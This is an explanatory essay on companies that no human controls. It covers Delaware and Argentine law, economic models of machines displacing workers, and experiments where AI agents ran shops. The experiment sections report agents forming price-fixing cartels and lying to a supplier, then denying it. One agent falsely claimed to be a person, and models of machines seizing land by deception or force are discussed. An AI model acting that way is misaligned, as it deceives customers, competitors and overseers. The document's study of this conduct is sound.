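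Delaware's corporation statute also lets a company's certificate of incorporation give the board's powers to other persons. An LLC counts as a person, so the certificate might be able to give those powers to an LLC run by software. A judge would be unlikely to approve this, because it would make the rule that directors must be human almost pointless. Anyone who wants to avoid that dispute can register the company as an LLC instead.

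The four state statutes that deny legal personhood to AI have an even larger gap. They would stop a judge from creating rights for an AI system directly, which was unlikely anyway. Bayern's method works without a court treating software as a person, because the company is the legal person. To block it, a statute would have to require every LLC to keep a human member or manager with the power to overrule its software. The statute would also have to forbid agreements that make this power impossible to use, so that it covers the company with 1,000 powerless members.

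Legislatures that have written laws for DAOs have cautiously moved in the opposite direction. Bayern notes that Vermont has created a type of LLC that may use blockchain technology for its governance "in whole or in part". Wyoming's DAO act, as first passed in 2021, let an organization call itself algorithmically managed only if its software could be updated. This condition excludes programs that can never be changed or corrected, but it doesn't settle who may update the software, and an operating agreement could leave that to the software as well.

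The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury's financial-crimes office, FinCEN, exempted all companies formed in the United States and kept the requirement only for foreign companies that register to do business there. LoPucki's complaint about anonymity therefore applies to a Virginia or Wyoming LLC about as strongly as when he made it.

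A complete register would help less with memberless companies than with ordinary shell companies, because the correct entry for the owner would be "none". That entry would still be useful to an inspector, and a founder who entered a false name instead would commit an offence before the company had done anything else.

### Argentina's bill

Argentina's national government is the first to try to provide for companies without staff in its general company law. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 statute. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, presented it to the Senate.

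Article 14 of the bill, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines an "automated company" as a company of any type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without needing employees or other people for its ordinary operation. If its systems cause damage, the company would pay out of its own assets. Its name would have to include the word "Automated", according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval.

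The bill also creates a legal form for DAOs, which may operate wholly or partly autonomously under rules in their founding document or their software. Members' shares can be digital tokens. A company that uses the technology only for record-keeping doesn't qualify.

Neither definition settles whether an automated company needs a human in charge. A firm can have no employees and still have human directors. Readers of the bill reached opposite conclusions on this point, and the government encouraged the confusion.

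In a *Financial Times* article on 4 June, Milei described a "non-human corporation". PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that human shareholders would be permitted but not required. Without them, such a company would be Bayern's memberless company, with government approval. Milei argued that these companies cannot exist without limited liability, and compared the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602.

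A month later, corporate lawyers disagreed in CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. On their reading, an automated company must have a human administrator who oversees its operations. Administrators may use AI to make decisions but remain responsible for supervising the results. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, said that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, likewise found that the bill required a human legal representative and a human promoter who has unlimited liability.

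Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the same text as allowing AI agents to sit on boards in place of people, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. That would go further than Delaware, which allows AI to manage a corporation only under human directors. On the lawyers' reading, the bill permits the same arrangement as Delaware.

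The bill's use of default rules also makes the more radical reading more plausible. According to La Nueva's *Miradas enfrentadas en el debate por las “Sociedades Automatizadas” y las DAO*, most of the new law would consist of such rules, which a company's bylaws could override. Bayern's whole argument started from a default rule of this kind. If the duty to have a human administrator were also a default, founders could use the bylaws to opt out of it.

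Opponents in the Senate concentrated on who would pay for harm. According to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026), Daniel Bensusán, vice-chair of the committee examining the bill, warned that nobody would answer for the damage such companies did. The company would in fact be liable with its own assets, but it might have very few, as the delivery firm did when it considered skipping brake inspections. Minutouno's *Del código al daño real* lists other complaints from critics, including the lack of compulsory insurance, the risk of money laundering through DAOs, and the difficulty of understanding why an AI system made a decision. The lack of insurance is the easiest of these problems to fix, and compulsory insurance would help an injured cyclist more than a human administrator with no money would.

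On 19 August the government made a concession. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible for them. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) quotes her promising "concrete, physical, human" control.

Her description of the change was less strict. She said the administrative body should include at least one *persona jurídica* competent to control automated systems. In Argentine law, that term means an organization, such as a company, not a human being. iProfesional also writes that the responsible party could be a human or an organization. If the final text allowed an organization to fill this role, one automated company could supervise another, much as Bayern's two LLCs own each other. To prevent that, the bill would have to require a human being at the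 end of every chain of supervising companies.

The bill has stalled, and the Senate has not published a final wording. It was still under debate in early October. Milei then called Congress into special session from 1 to 31 December to consider eleven subjects. The two chambers may deal only with those subjects (El Litoral, *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira*, 2026), and the companies bill is not one of them. Unless Milei adds it, the bill can't become law before 2027.

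Argentina is nevertheless a good test of LoPucki's claim about charter competition. The president's office told CNA that it wants to attract people to set up automated companies there, which is the motive LoPucki describes. One lawyer in Buenos Aires province had received more than a dozen inquiries from entrepreneurs in Argentina and abroad. Yonathan Arbel, one of the law professors behind the A-corp proposal, thought Argentina could gain a "huge competitive advantage".

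So far, the competition has not removed the need for a human. The president's office said in July that no company had promised any investment in connection with the bill, while senators could easily imagine an injured voter with nobody to sue. Even the friendlier parts of the bill come with conditions that the intended customers dislike. DAOs would have to identify and register the people who use their tokens, and a former head of Argentina's Bitcoin association doubted that the blockchain world would accept this. A less cautious country might still allow such companies, and by LoPucki's argument one country is enough.

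### What governments can reach from outside

If one state or country allowed a company that no person controls, that would settle only whether the company exists. The internal affairs doctrine covers how a company governs itself, so a Virginia company would still have to follow Ohio's road rules in Ohio, and foreign governments may be less accommodating than other US states. A delivery company with no members would need number plates, insurance and a depot in the town where it works, and the town's government could impound a van without first challenging the company's operating agreement.

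A company that works only online has less to impound, but it still needs computers to run on. AI agents use a lot of computing power, most of it in large data centres with known owners and high electricity bills. A government could make data centres ask each customer for the name of a responsible person, much as they might ask for an A-corp's certificate. This would work well against a company that needs thousands of processors, but badly against a small program that can run on a laptop.

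Bank accounts are a similar point of control, and governments have more practice with them. Banks already have to know who their customers are, so a company that can't identify a person behind it will have trouble opening an account. It could use cryptocurrency instead, as Alexander's imagined ride-hailing program does. But the garage and the landlord mostly want ordinary money, so the company would have to go through an exchange or find a person to pay them on its behalf.

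Taxes deal with a danger that the other measures miss, which is an honest company that nobody owns and that keeps everything it earns. If such companies earned 5% a year on their assets after other taxes, an annual levy of 5% on those assets would stop them from growing, and a smaller levy would slow their growth to the pace of human savers. The tax office would need to know which companies have no human owners, but it wouldn't need to know anything about their software. Founders would have an obvious reason to list people as owners to avoid the levy, though a tax inspector can at least check whether those people ever receive any money.

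Limiting access to the courts may be the most useful way to control such companies, because that access is much of what makes a company worth having. A legislature could bar a company with no responsible human from enforcing its contracts. The forty shops could then take delivery and refuse to pay, and no supplier would give the firm credit. Victims could still sue. Bayern's question about unwinding millions of past transactions would hardly come up, because the company would lose its customers long before a judge had to decide whether it existed.

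The easiest way around nearly all of these measures is to pay somebody to be the responsible human. Companies already hire nominee directors, who sign what they are told to sign and know little about the business. How well the measures work depends on what a nominee stands to lose. If the penalty is a small fine, a company can find a willing nominee for a few hundred dollars a year. If nominees are liable for all the damage the company can't pay for, they will charge far more, and sensible ones will ask for an off switch that works before they sign.

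## When machines would outcompete people: the economic conditions

Even where the law allows a company that no person controls, the company has to cover its costs. If the delivery firm's agents and robot vans cost more in electricity, chips and repairs than the forty shops pay for deliveries, the firm will close even if no regulator acts. If they cost less, they may replace the drivers, and then it matters whether the drivers have income besides wages.

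Economists can state the conditions for each outcome fairly precisely. They disagree about how far wages would fall, mostly because they make different assumptions about what is scarce and who owns it.

### People and machines in one model

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) describes people and machines in the same terms, whereas economics normally treats people as agents with wants and machines as equipment. In the model, both supply work and absorb resources, and their numbers grow or shrink depending on how much they absorb. People absorb food and housing, while machines absorb electricity, repairs and spare parts. The model does not assume that machines are conscious.

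Machines already take up a good part of the economy if investment is counted as spending on machines, as Korinek (2019) does in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*. He puts investment at 18% of US spending in mid-2018 and human consumption at 68%. He also mentions horses, which lived in symbiosis with people for centuries until tractors made them useless on farms. The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1983 that human work would go the same way. But unlike horses, many people own land, houses or shares, which could still give them an income if their work lost its value.

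Each kind of worker has a subsistence cost, the resources it needs per period to keep its numbers constant. Its numbers grow if it gets more than that and shrink if it gets less. The economist Thomas Malthus made this assumption about people around 1800. It describes people in rich countries badly, since they have fewer children as they get richer, but it fits machines quite well, because firms keep buying robots as long as each new one would earn more than it costs.

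### When machines are worth keeping

In the simplest version of the model, the economy makes a single good:

- Y = T^a × (Ah × Lh + Am × Lm)^(1 − a)

Y is output, and T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Lh and Lm are the numbers of people and machines, and Ah and Am are their productivities. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to whoever owns T.

The most important assumption is the plus sign, which means that machines can replace people at everything. If a robot does three times as much work as a driver, one robot and three drivers are interchangeable. If the formula multiplied the two kinds of work instead, more machines would make each person more valuable. The exponent 1 − a means that each extra worker adds less than the one before, because they all share the same land.

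Suppose there are no machines at first. The number of people grows until output per person has fallen to their subsistence cost, sh. One more person would add only (1 − a) times this average, because newcomers crowd the land. A machine does Am/Ah times as much work as a person, so the first machine adds (1 − a) × sh × Am/Ah. It is worth keeping if this exceeds its own subsistence cost, sm. Rearranged, the test is:

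- (1 − a) × Am/sm > Ah/sh

The test compares how much work a machine and a person each do per unit of upkeep. If landowners receive half of all income, a machine has to do more than twice as much as a person to pass. If they receive 5%, it has to do only about 5% more. Below the threshold, people who owned everything would be better off without machines. Above it, machines produce more than they use up, and the surplus can support more people than the economy could without machines.

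To illustrate the effect on wages, suppose a is 1/2 and T, Ah, Am and sh are all 1. Suppose also that sm is 1/4, so machines are as productive as people but need only a quarter of the upkeep. The left side of the test is then 2 and the right side is 1, so machines are worth keeping.

If people own the land, they add machines until the last one adds just enough output to cover its upkeep of 1/4. This happens when there are 4 people and machines in total, which makes output 2. Output must also equal total upkeep, so the number of people plus a quarter of the number of machines must be 2. Only 4/3 people and 8/3 machines satisfy both conditions.

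| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | Wage for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| People | 4/3 | 8/3 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Half each | about 0.93 | about 8.7 | about 3.1 | about 0.16 |
| Machines | 0 | 16 | 4 | 1/8, if anyone were left to earn it |

In the second row, a person earns the same as a machine, which is only a quarter of what the person needs. People survive because they also collect rent. Their wages total 1/3 and their rent totals 1, which together support exactly 4/3 people at subsistence. If the population stayed at 1 instead, each person could live 25% above subsistence.

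In the last row, machines own the land and spend the rent on more machines. A person would earn 1/8 and receive no rent, so people die out. The two cases use the same technology and differ only in who owns the land. Output is also twice as high without people, so a government that judged the economy by its size would see no problem.

Korinek offers two readings of the second row. Either people own everything, including the machines, or the machines are "emancipated but broke", with a right to their wages but no land. The numbers are the same in both cases because a free machine's wages exactly cover its upkeep. So in this model, letting AI agents keep what they earn would harm people only if the agents earned more than their upkeep and used the difference to buy land.

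*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, a later set of slides by Korinek (2018), lists ways this could happen. Machines might start out with some property, or accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient than people. They might also gain it outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. One of his remedies is a "human reservation", which would give people restricted property rights, presumably rights they could not sell.

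### Three ways people could survive

Korinek argues that if machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and the human population will both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds.

People survive if machines have no property rights and all the rent goes to people, but their wages can still fall. In the example, the wage under human ownership equals Ah × sm/Am, so it falls whenever machines improve. If machines became ten times as productive, the wage would drop from 1/4 to 1/40, while rent would support about ten people instead of 4/3.

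This condition is stricter than necessary. In the third row of the table, people have lost half the land but are almost as numerous as before there were machines. People who kept any fixed share of the land could fence it off and farm it without machines, however productive machines became elsewhere. They die out only if their share keeps shrinking, for example because they sell a little land each year to pay for food.

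People also survive if machines have no use for the scarce resources that people live on. If machines needed only desert and sunlight, they could multiply without making farmland more expensive. People can't easily rely on this, because farmland can also hold solar panels and data centres, and both people and machines need energy. Machines that moved into space would compete less with people, at least until they had a use for the resources left on Earth.

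The remaining possibility is that machines can't do without human work. That work would have to be essential, not just useful, for making something machines need. If only people could repair the equipment that makes chips, for example, machines would have to keep some people alive and pay them enough to stay. This protection would last until somebody built a robot that could do the job. Catalini and colleagues in effect assume something similar when they count machine work as useful only if people can check it.

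### Why machine firms would not need human customers

Korinek calls it a fallacy to object, as many do, that machines can't take over the economy because firms need people to buy what they make. In the last row of the table, sixteen machines produce 4 units of output and use up all 4 in electricity, parts and new machines, so all the output is sold even though there are no people.

Companies need customers who can pay, but those customers don't have to be human. A data centre that earns money can buy electricity just as a household can. Much business spending already works like this. A truck maker can sell a truck to a mining company without knowing whether the ore will end up in a kitchen or in another truck. The difference today is that people own both companies and eventually expect to spend the profits on themselves.

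Machine ownership of the land also explains why the surplus would go back into machines, which Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots left unexplained. If people owned the land, the same factories would produce more for people.

The model describes where an economy settles but leaves out what happens on the way. If households lost their wages within a year or two, many shops and restaurants would close long before machine-run firms replaced households as buyers. The result could be a terrible recession, and governments might well slow automation in response. But a recession would not mean that an economy without human customers is impossible.

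### Where machine-run firms get their edge

Whether machines pass Korinek's test depends on how much work they do relative to the cost of their upkeep. This ratio is improving quickly for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that since 2023 the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year on tests of maths, science and games. At that rate, an agent that was ten times too expensive to replace an accountant would be cheap enough within a year. Robot vans won't improve as fast, because they also need tyres and batteries.

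Firms made up of AI agents may have further advantages that don't show up when one agent is compared with one worker. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Patel argues that people overlook these advantages because they think of AI as a clever assistant. One advantage is that AI agents can be copied. The delivery firm could open in ten more towns at once by copying its AI manager, including everything it has learned about late vans and difficult customers.

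Patel adds that AI systems can be distilled and merged. Distilling means training a small, cheap model to imitate a larger one, so the firm could use the large model for planning and small ones for routine complaints. Merging would combine what separate copies had learned. Human firms try to combine what their employees know through meetings and manuals, but much gets lost. Patel expects AI firms to grow and improve faster than any before them, and he expects competition to select among them faster too.

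AI agents could also make it cheaper to deal with other firms. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using a market is expensive. A buyer has to find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps its promises, so hiring an employee is often easier. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could do much of this work at very low cost. The delivery firm might then stop employing a mechanic and ask two hundred garages for a quote whenever a van needed repairs.

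It isn't clear whether this would make firms larger or smaller. Easier contracting favours buying from outsiders, but managers that can be copied make it easier to run a huge company. Some of the gain may also disappear when everyone has agents. Shahidi and colleagues point out that employers have already been overwhelmed because applying for jobs has become easier, with many receiving several times as many applications as before. If every firm in the region asked two hundred garages for quotes, the garages might start charging for them.

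Christiano's reply to Critch applies here too, because a firm that serves its owners can have all these advantages. The advantages are therefore a much better explanation of how machines could come to dominate the running of companies than of how they could come to dominate ownership.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Comparative advantage is the usual reason for thinking people will still have work when machines are better at everything. Salib and Goldstein rely on it to argue that people and AIs could keep trading. The principle is sound, but we can't tell from it how much people would earn.

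Suppose a human driver delivers ten parcels an hour. A robot van delivers twenty and costs $2 an hour to run, or ten cents a parcel. No firm will pay the driver more than ten cents a parcel, which is $1 an hour. If robots are a hundred times better than people at warehouse work but only twice as good at deliveries, she has a comparative advantage in deliveries. A firm could hire her for 80 cents an hour, move the robot to the warehouse for half of each hour, and make more money. She is better off than with no job, but she can't live on that wage.

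In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) makes the general point that comparative advantage shows both sides gain from trade, but is compatible with any wage above zero, including one too low to pay for food.

The driver's wage depends on how scarce robots are. If demand from other firms raised the price of hiring a robot to $60 an hour, replacing her would cost $30 an hour, and she could earn almost that much. AI agents will probably stay scarce for a few years. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once, while the world has more than three billion workers. But efficient open models could number in the billions, which would cap wages at a lower level for any job they can do.

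*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the whole economy on this principle. It assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. In the long run, a worker then earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them at the task that is hardest for machines. If replacing an accountant takes fifty units of computing power at 40 cents each, the accountant earns no more than $20.

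That ceiling stops rising while the economy continues to grow. Suppose wages and computing power each bring in $100 billion. If the income from computing power then doubles ten times while total wages stay the same, it reaches $102,400 billion and labour's share falls to about 0.1%. Almost all income then goes to the owners of computers, even though nobody's wage has been cut.

Restrepo explains why machines would end up doing some of every kind of essential work, such as farming and power generation. The human workforce stays about the same size, so any essential job left entirely to people would soon limit the growth of the whole economy. People might keep some inessential work to themselves, such as crafts or hospitality, but that work would pay less than it would cost to automate.

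### Whether wages would fall below today's

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. A small group could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If wages outside fell below what people could earn in the zone, more people would move there in an efficient economy. This argument holds only if human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and machine-run firms might outbid them for both.

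The main difference between Restrepo's model and Korinek's is whether the supply of land is fixed. In Korinek's example it is, and this drives wages down. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and adds that even if it didn't, wages and rents together would not fall. This holds in Korinek's example. With the population fixed at 1, a person's wage falls from 1/2 to 1/4 while the rent rises from 1/2 to 1, so the total rises from 1 to 5/4, although a worker who owns no land loses half their income.

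Land probably matters much less today than in the example. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel say that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income. On Barnett's version of the formula, if the number of workers and the amount of equipment both grew a thousandfold while technology stayed the same, wages would fall by about 29% with a land share of 5%, compared with 97% with a land share of one half. With the 5% share, a 41% improvement in technology would be enough to keep wages where they were.

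In Korinek's formula, with land's share (a) set to 5%, wages would fall to a quarter of subsistence only when people and machines together did about 400 billion times as much work as people had done alone. The very low wage in the example is therefore partly a result of the large share it gives to land. The formula also assumes that this share never changes. Trammell and Patel expect it to stay low for a long time and then rise, perhaps to 100%, once solar panels and robot factories have filled the world.

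Barnett is hopeful about wages in the early years, because AI could speed up invention and make all work more productive. He doubts this can last, since technology must eventually reach physical limits. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology reaches those limits, only scarcity would affect wages. A shortage of ordinary equipment could also lower wages much sooner, because a country can add computers faster than it can build railways. In January 2025, he guessed there was a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

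What happens over the next few decades depends on the order in which machines learn to do tasks, so the long-run limit is little help in predicting it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power they require. In its model, machines can do every task below a certain threshold at any given time, and that threshold keeps rising. The tasks complement each other, so cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

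Automation raises wages at first, but stops doing so when workers crowd into too few remaining tasks. Labour stops being scarce when the share of automated tasks reaches capital/(capital + labour), with both measured in units that do the same amount of work. With equal amounts of each, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at about 91%; wages rise steeply until about 80% of tasks are automated, then fall by roughly 85% within a few percentage points of further automation.

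Wages thus depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. If a burst of automation replaces office workers but leaves many harder tasks to people, wages can collapse and later recover, once firms have built enough equipment to make workers scarce again. If enough tasks always remain beyond machines, wages can rise forever. But if machines learn to do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. A fixed supply of minerals or other materials makes the collapse worse.

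"Collapse" here means that wages fall from a high peak. In Korinek and Suh's model, if technology is otherwise unchanged, the wage under full automation equals the wage with no automation. This reconciles their pessimistic result with Restrepo's optimistic one, because he also compares the future with an economy that has no computers. Workers could earn more than they would in that economy and still lose most of what they earn today.

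Restrepo describes the same danger during the transition. In his account, machines take over gradually and total wages keep rising if computing power is the limit. But if computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can cause a sudden drop in wages, and the last one always does so for the workers affected. Forecasts for this decade are milder. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32% higher by 2030, while pay in office and other mental work is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI.

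### Work that people want people to do

Even if machines could do every job, they might not be able to supply everything people want. Some listeners, for example, will pay to hear a person play the banjo even if a robot can play it perfectly. Philip Trammell takes this possibility seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) because even a mild taste for human work could have a large effect.

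In his example, machine-made goods can give a person up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human work can add at most 1. Although people can live very well without human work, its share of spending grows as machine-made goods become abundant. When someone already has plenty of these goods, doubling them adds almost nothing, while a concert still adds something. In his formula, with one unit of human work per person, labour receives about 52% of spending when each person has 5 units of machine-made goods, and about 99% when each has 10.

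Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to shrink. In the example, machines only make more of the same goods, whereas firms invent new products when people tire of old ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and cheese and spend all their money on singers, but people got cars and telephones. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of US output today, and wages in that industry come to less than 0.6%.

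People's limited time also restricts demand for human work. If machines provide much better entertainment, some people won't spend an evening listening to human musicians, even if the concert is free. Rich people could also spend without limit on things that need no human work, such as longer lives, or on beating each other in lawsuits and wars.

Another difficulty is that people can pay for human banjo players only if they have an income. In the last row of Korinek's table, machines receive all the income, so a human taste for live music has no effect on wages. A taste for human work might spread money from rich people to musicians and waiters, but it doesn't stop wealth from moving to machines.

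Korinek and Suh consider a scenario in which society chooses to reserve some jobs for people, such as priests and judges. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", labour could stay scarce and wages could keep growing. Reserving jobs is more reliable than depending on customers' taste for human work, because a law can require a human judge even when a machine would be cheaper. It also sacrifices more output.

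### Who would own the machines

If wages become a small part of income, most people's living standards will depend on what they own or what the government gives them. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but still leave most people much better off, partly because people also earn income from investments.

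But many people have few investments. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% own no stocks. Housing makes up roughly half of what the poorer half of the population owns. An ordinary family house probably wouldn't gain much value from an AI boom, because it is of no use to robot factories. The biggest gains may go to private start-ups, which small investors usually can't buy into.

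In the past, wealth inequality partly corrected itself. When owners built more factories, workers became scarcer and wages rose, while each additional factory earned less. Trammell and Patel compare this to hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. If robots can do the work, the correction stops. People who start out rich and save more than others then pull further ahead, and nobody can catch up by working. Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the richest and most patient savers or their heirs.

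This conclusion needs strong assumptions. Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that it is much harder for labour's share to fall to practically zero than to fall from 60% to 30%. A fall to practically zero would require either machines that are perfect substitutes for people or unlimited accumulation of capital. Restrepo's model assumes unlimited accumulation, so labour's share can vanish even though people keep a comparative advantage in some tasks. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, points to other assumptions, such as stable inheritance across generations and a world that still supports human life. An AI takeover, a war or a revolution would change the outcome.

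Even if all these assumptions hold, the richest savers need not be people. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to trusts and foundations that have committed to spending slowly. American foundations normally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow their growth if their investments earned several times as much. An autonomous company could be an extreme version of such a trust, and wealth could pass to it in the same way as to the automated charity that reinvests all its returns.

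The higher returns that make this possible would also make it harder to tax. A 5% levy on assets would do little to restrain an ownerless company that earned 50% a year. Companies could also shift their capital abroad more quickly to avoid a tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the capital after about a decade at 5% interest, or after at most a year at 100%. Countries would have to agree on a common tax, and each would be tempted to undercut the others.

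Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. For now, a land tax could not replace a tax on capital, because it can't raise more than the income from natural resources, which is about 5% of the total. But in Korinek's model, machines endanger people by bidding up the price of scarce resources, which would also raise the rent on those resources and the revenue from taxing it. A government that collected the rent and shared it out could keep people alive even after machines had bought the land, as long as the machines could not persuade the government to stop.

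## How AI agents have done when given a business to run

Korinek's test compares the work a machine does with the cost of keeping it running. Since 2025, researchers have given AI agents a shop, some money and an instruction to make a profit, to see whether they could pass this test as managers. The agents have improved a lot. An early one sold goods for less than it had paid, while the best now make thousands of dollars a year in simulations. But in the newest test with real customers, which ended in December 2026, all fifteen businesses lost money.

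### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, an experiment it called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, restocked the fridge and acted as its wholesaler without telling Claudius.

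The shop lost money, often through mistakes that few human shopkeepers would make. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It offered Anthropic's staff a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also claimed for a while to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

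Anthropic attributed many of these errors to missing tools and to training that had made the model too eager to please, and it tested that explanation in a second phase. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, could always see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business rarely had a week when it lost money, and it opened branches in New York and London. Requiring research was among the most useful changes because it led to higher prices and more realistic delivery dates.

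A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. This is a small real example of the problem Catalini and colleagues expect when firms use one AI system to check another.

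People still had to step in when the agents made mistakes. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and it once announced that the staff had elected a human chief executive. People also delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and approved every purchase.

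The improvement came partly because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, where AI agents ran a kiosk in the newsroom, had not tired of it. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that these agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The shop also agreed to replace its AI chief executive with a journalist, according to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*. Few shops have customers who try this hard to cheat them for fun, but any shop that became known for giving in would soon attract people looking to profit from it.

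### A simulated year with a vending machine

Models are hard to compare when each one meets different customers, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The run ends if the agent fails to pay for the site for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance after a year, averaged over five runs.

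Scores rose quickly in 2026. Early in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, about $8,000. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515, over $4,300 more than the second-place model. Andon finds that the best models keep working at a steady pace all year and buy their stock cheaply, by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

A skilled person could probably still do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times Astra's balance, though this isn't a score that somebody achieved. Andon's trend line rises by $822 a month, and at that pace the best model would need almost five more years to reach that figure, but a single new model can bring several months' progress at once.

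The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which Princeton researchers had AI agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each agent began with $1 million and no customers. It had to pay costs at once but received money only on billing dates, and it had to guess how satisfied customers were from complaints and cancellations. The company went bankrupt if its balance ever fell below zero. Only three models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished with more than $1 million. A simple program that followed fixed rules and used no AI beat nearly all the models. This comparison matters because a firm could usually use fixed rules instead of an AI manager for almost nothing.

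Andon has also made agents compete with each other, and some made money in ways that would get a real company into trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. In a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using such tactics, so newer models are not always more honest.

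The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell agents that only the final bank balance counts. The cartels therefore show what some agents do when their only stated aim is money, the same aim Stross attributes to corporations. They don't show that agents would do the same in a real company with a lawyer and different instructions. But an owner who judged an agent only by its profits might unknowingly reward it for forming cartels.

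### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In 2026 Andon moved from office fridges to a shop in San Francisco. It rented the shop for three years at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which has run on several Claude models, chose the stock, advertised jobs, interviewed about twenty people by video call with its camera off, and hired two employees. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April and sells candles, games, snacks and books, including some about the dangers of AI.

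The shop has made sales but no profit. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. The average fall was about $7,800 a month, slightly more than the rent. The true loss may be smaller, because some of the money presumably went on furniture and stock that the shop still has, or larger, if Andon pays some of the bills from another account. At that rate, the remaining money would last about eight more months.

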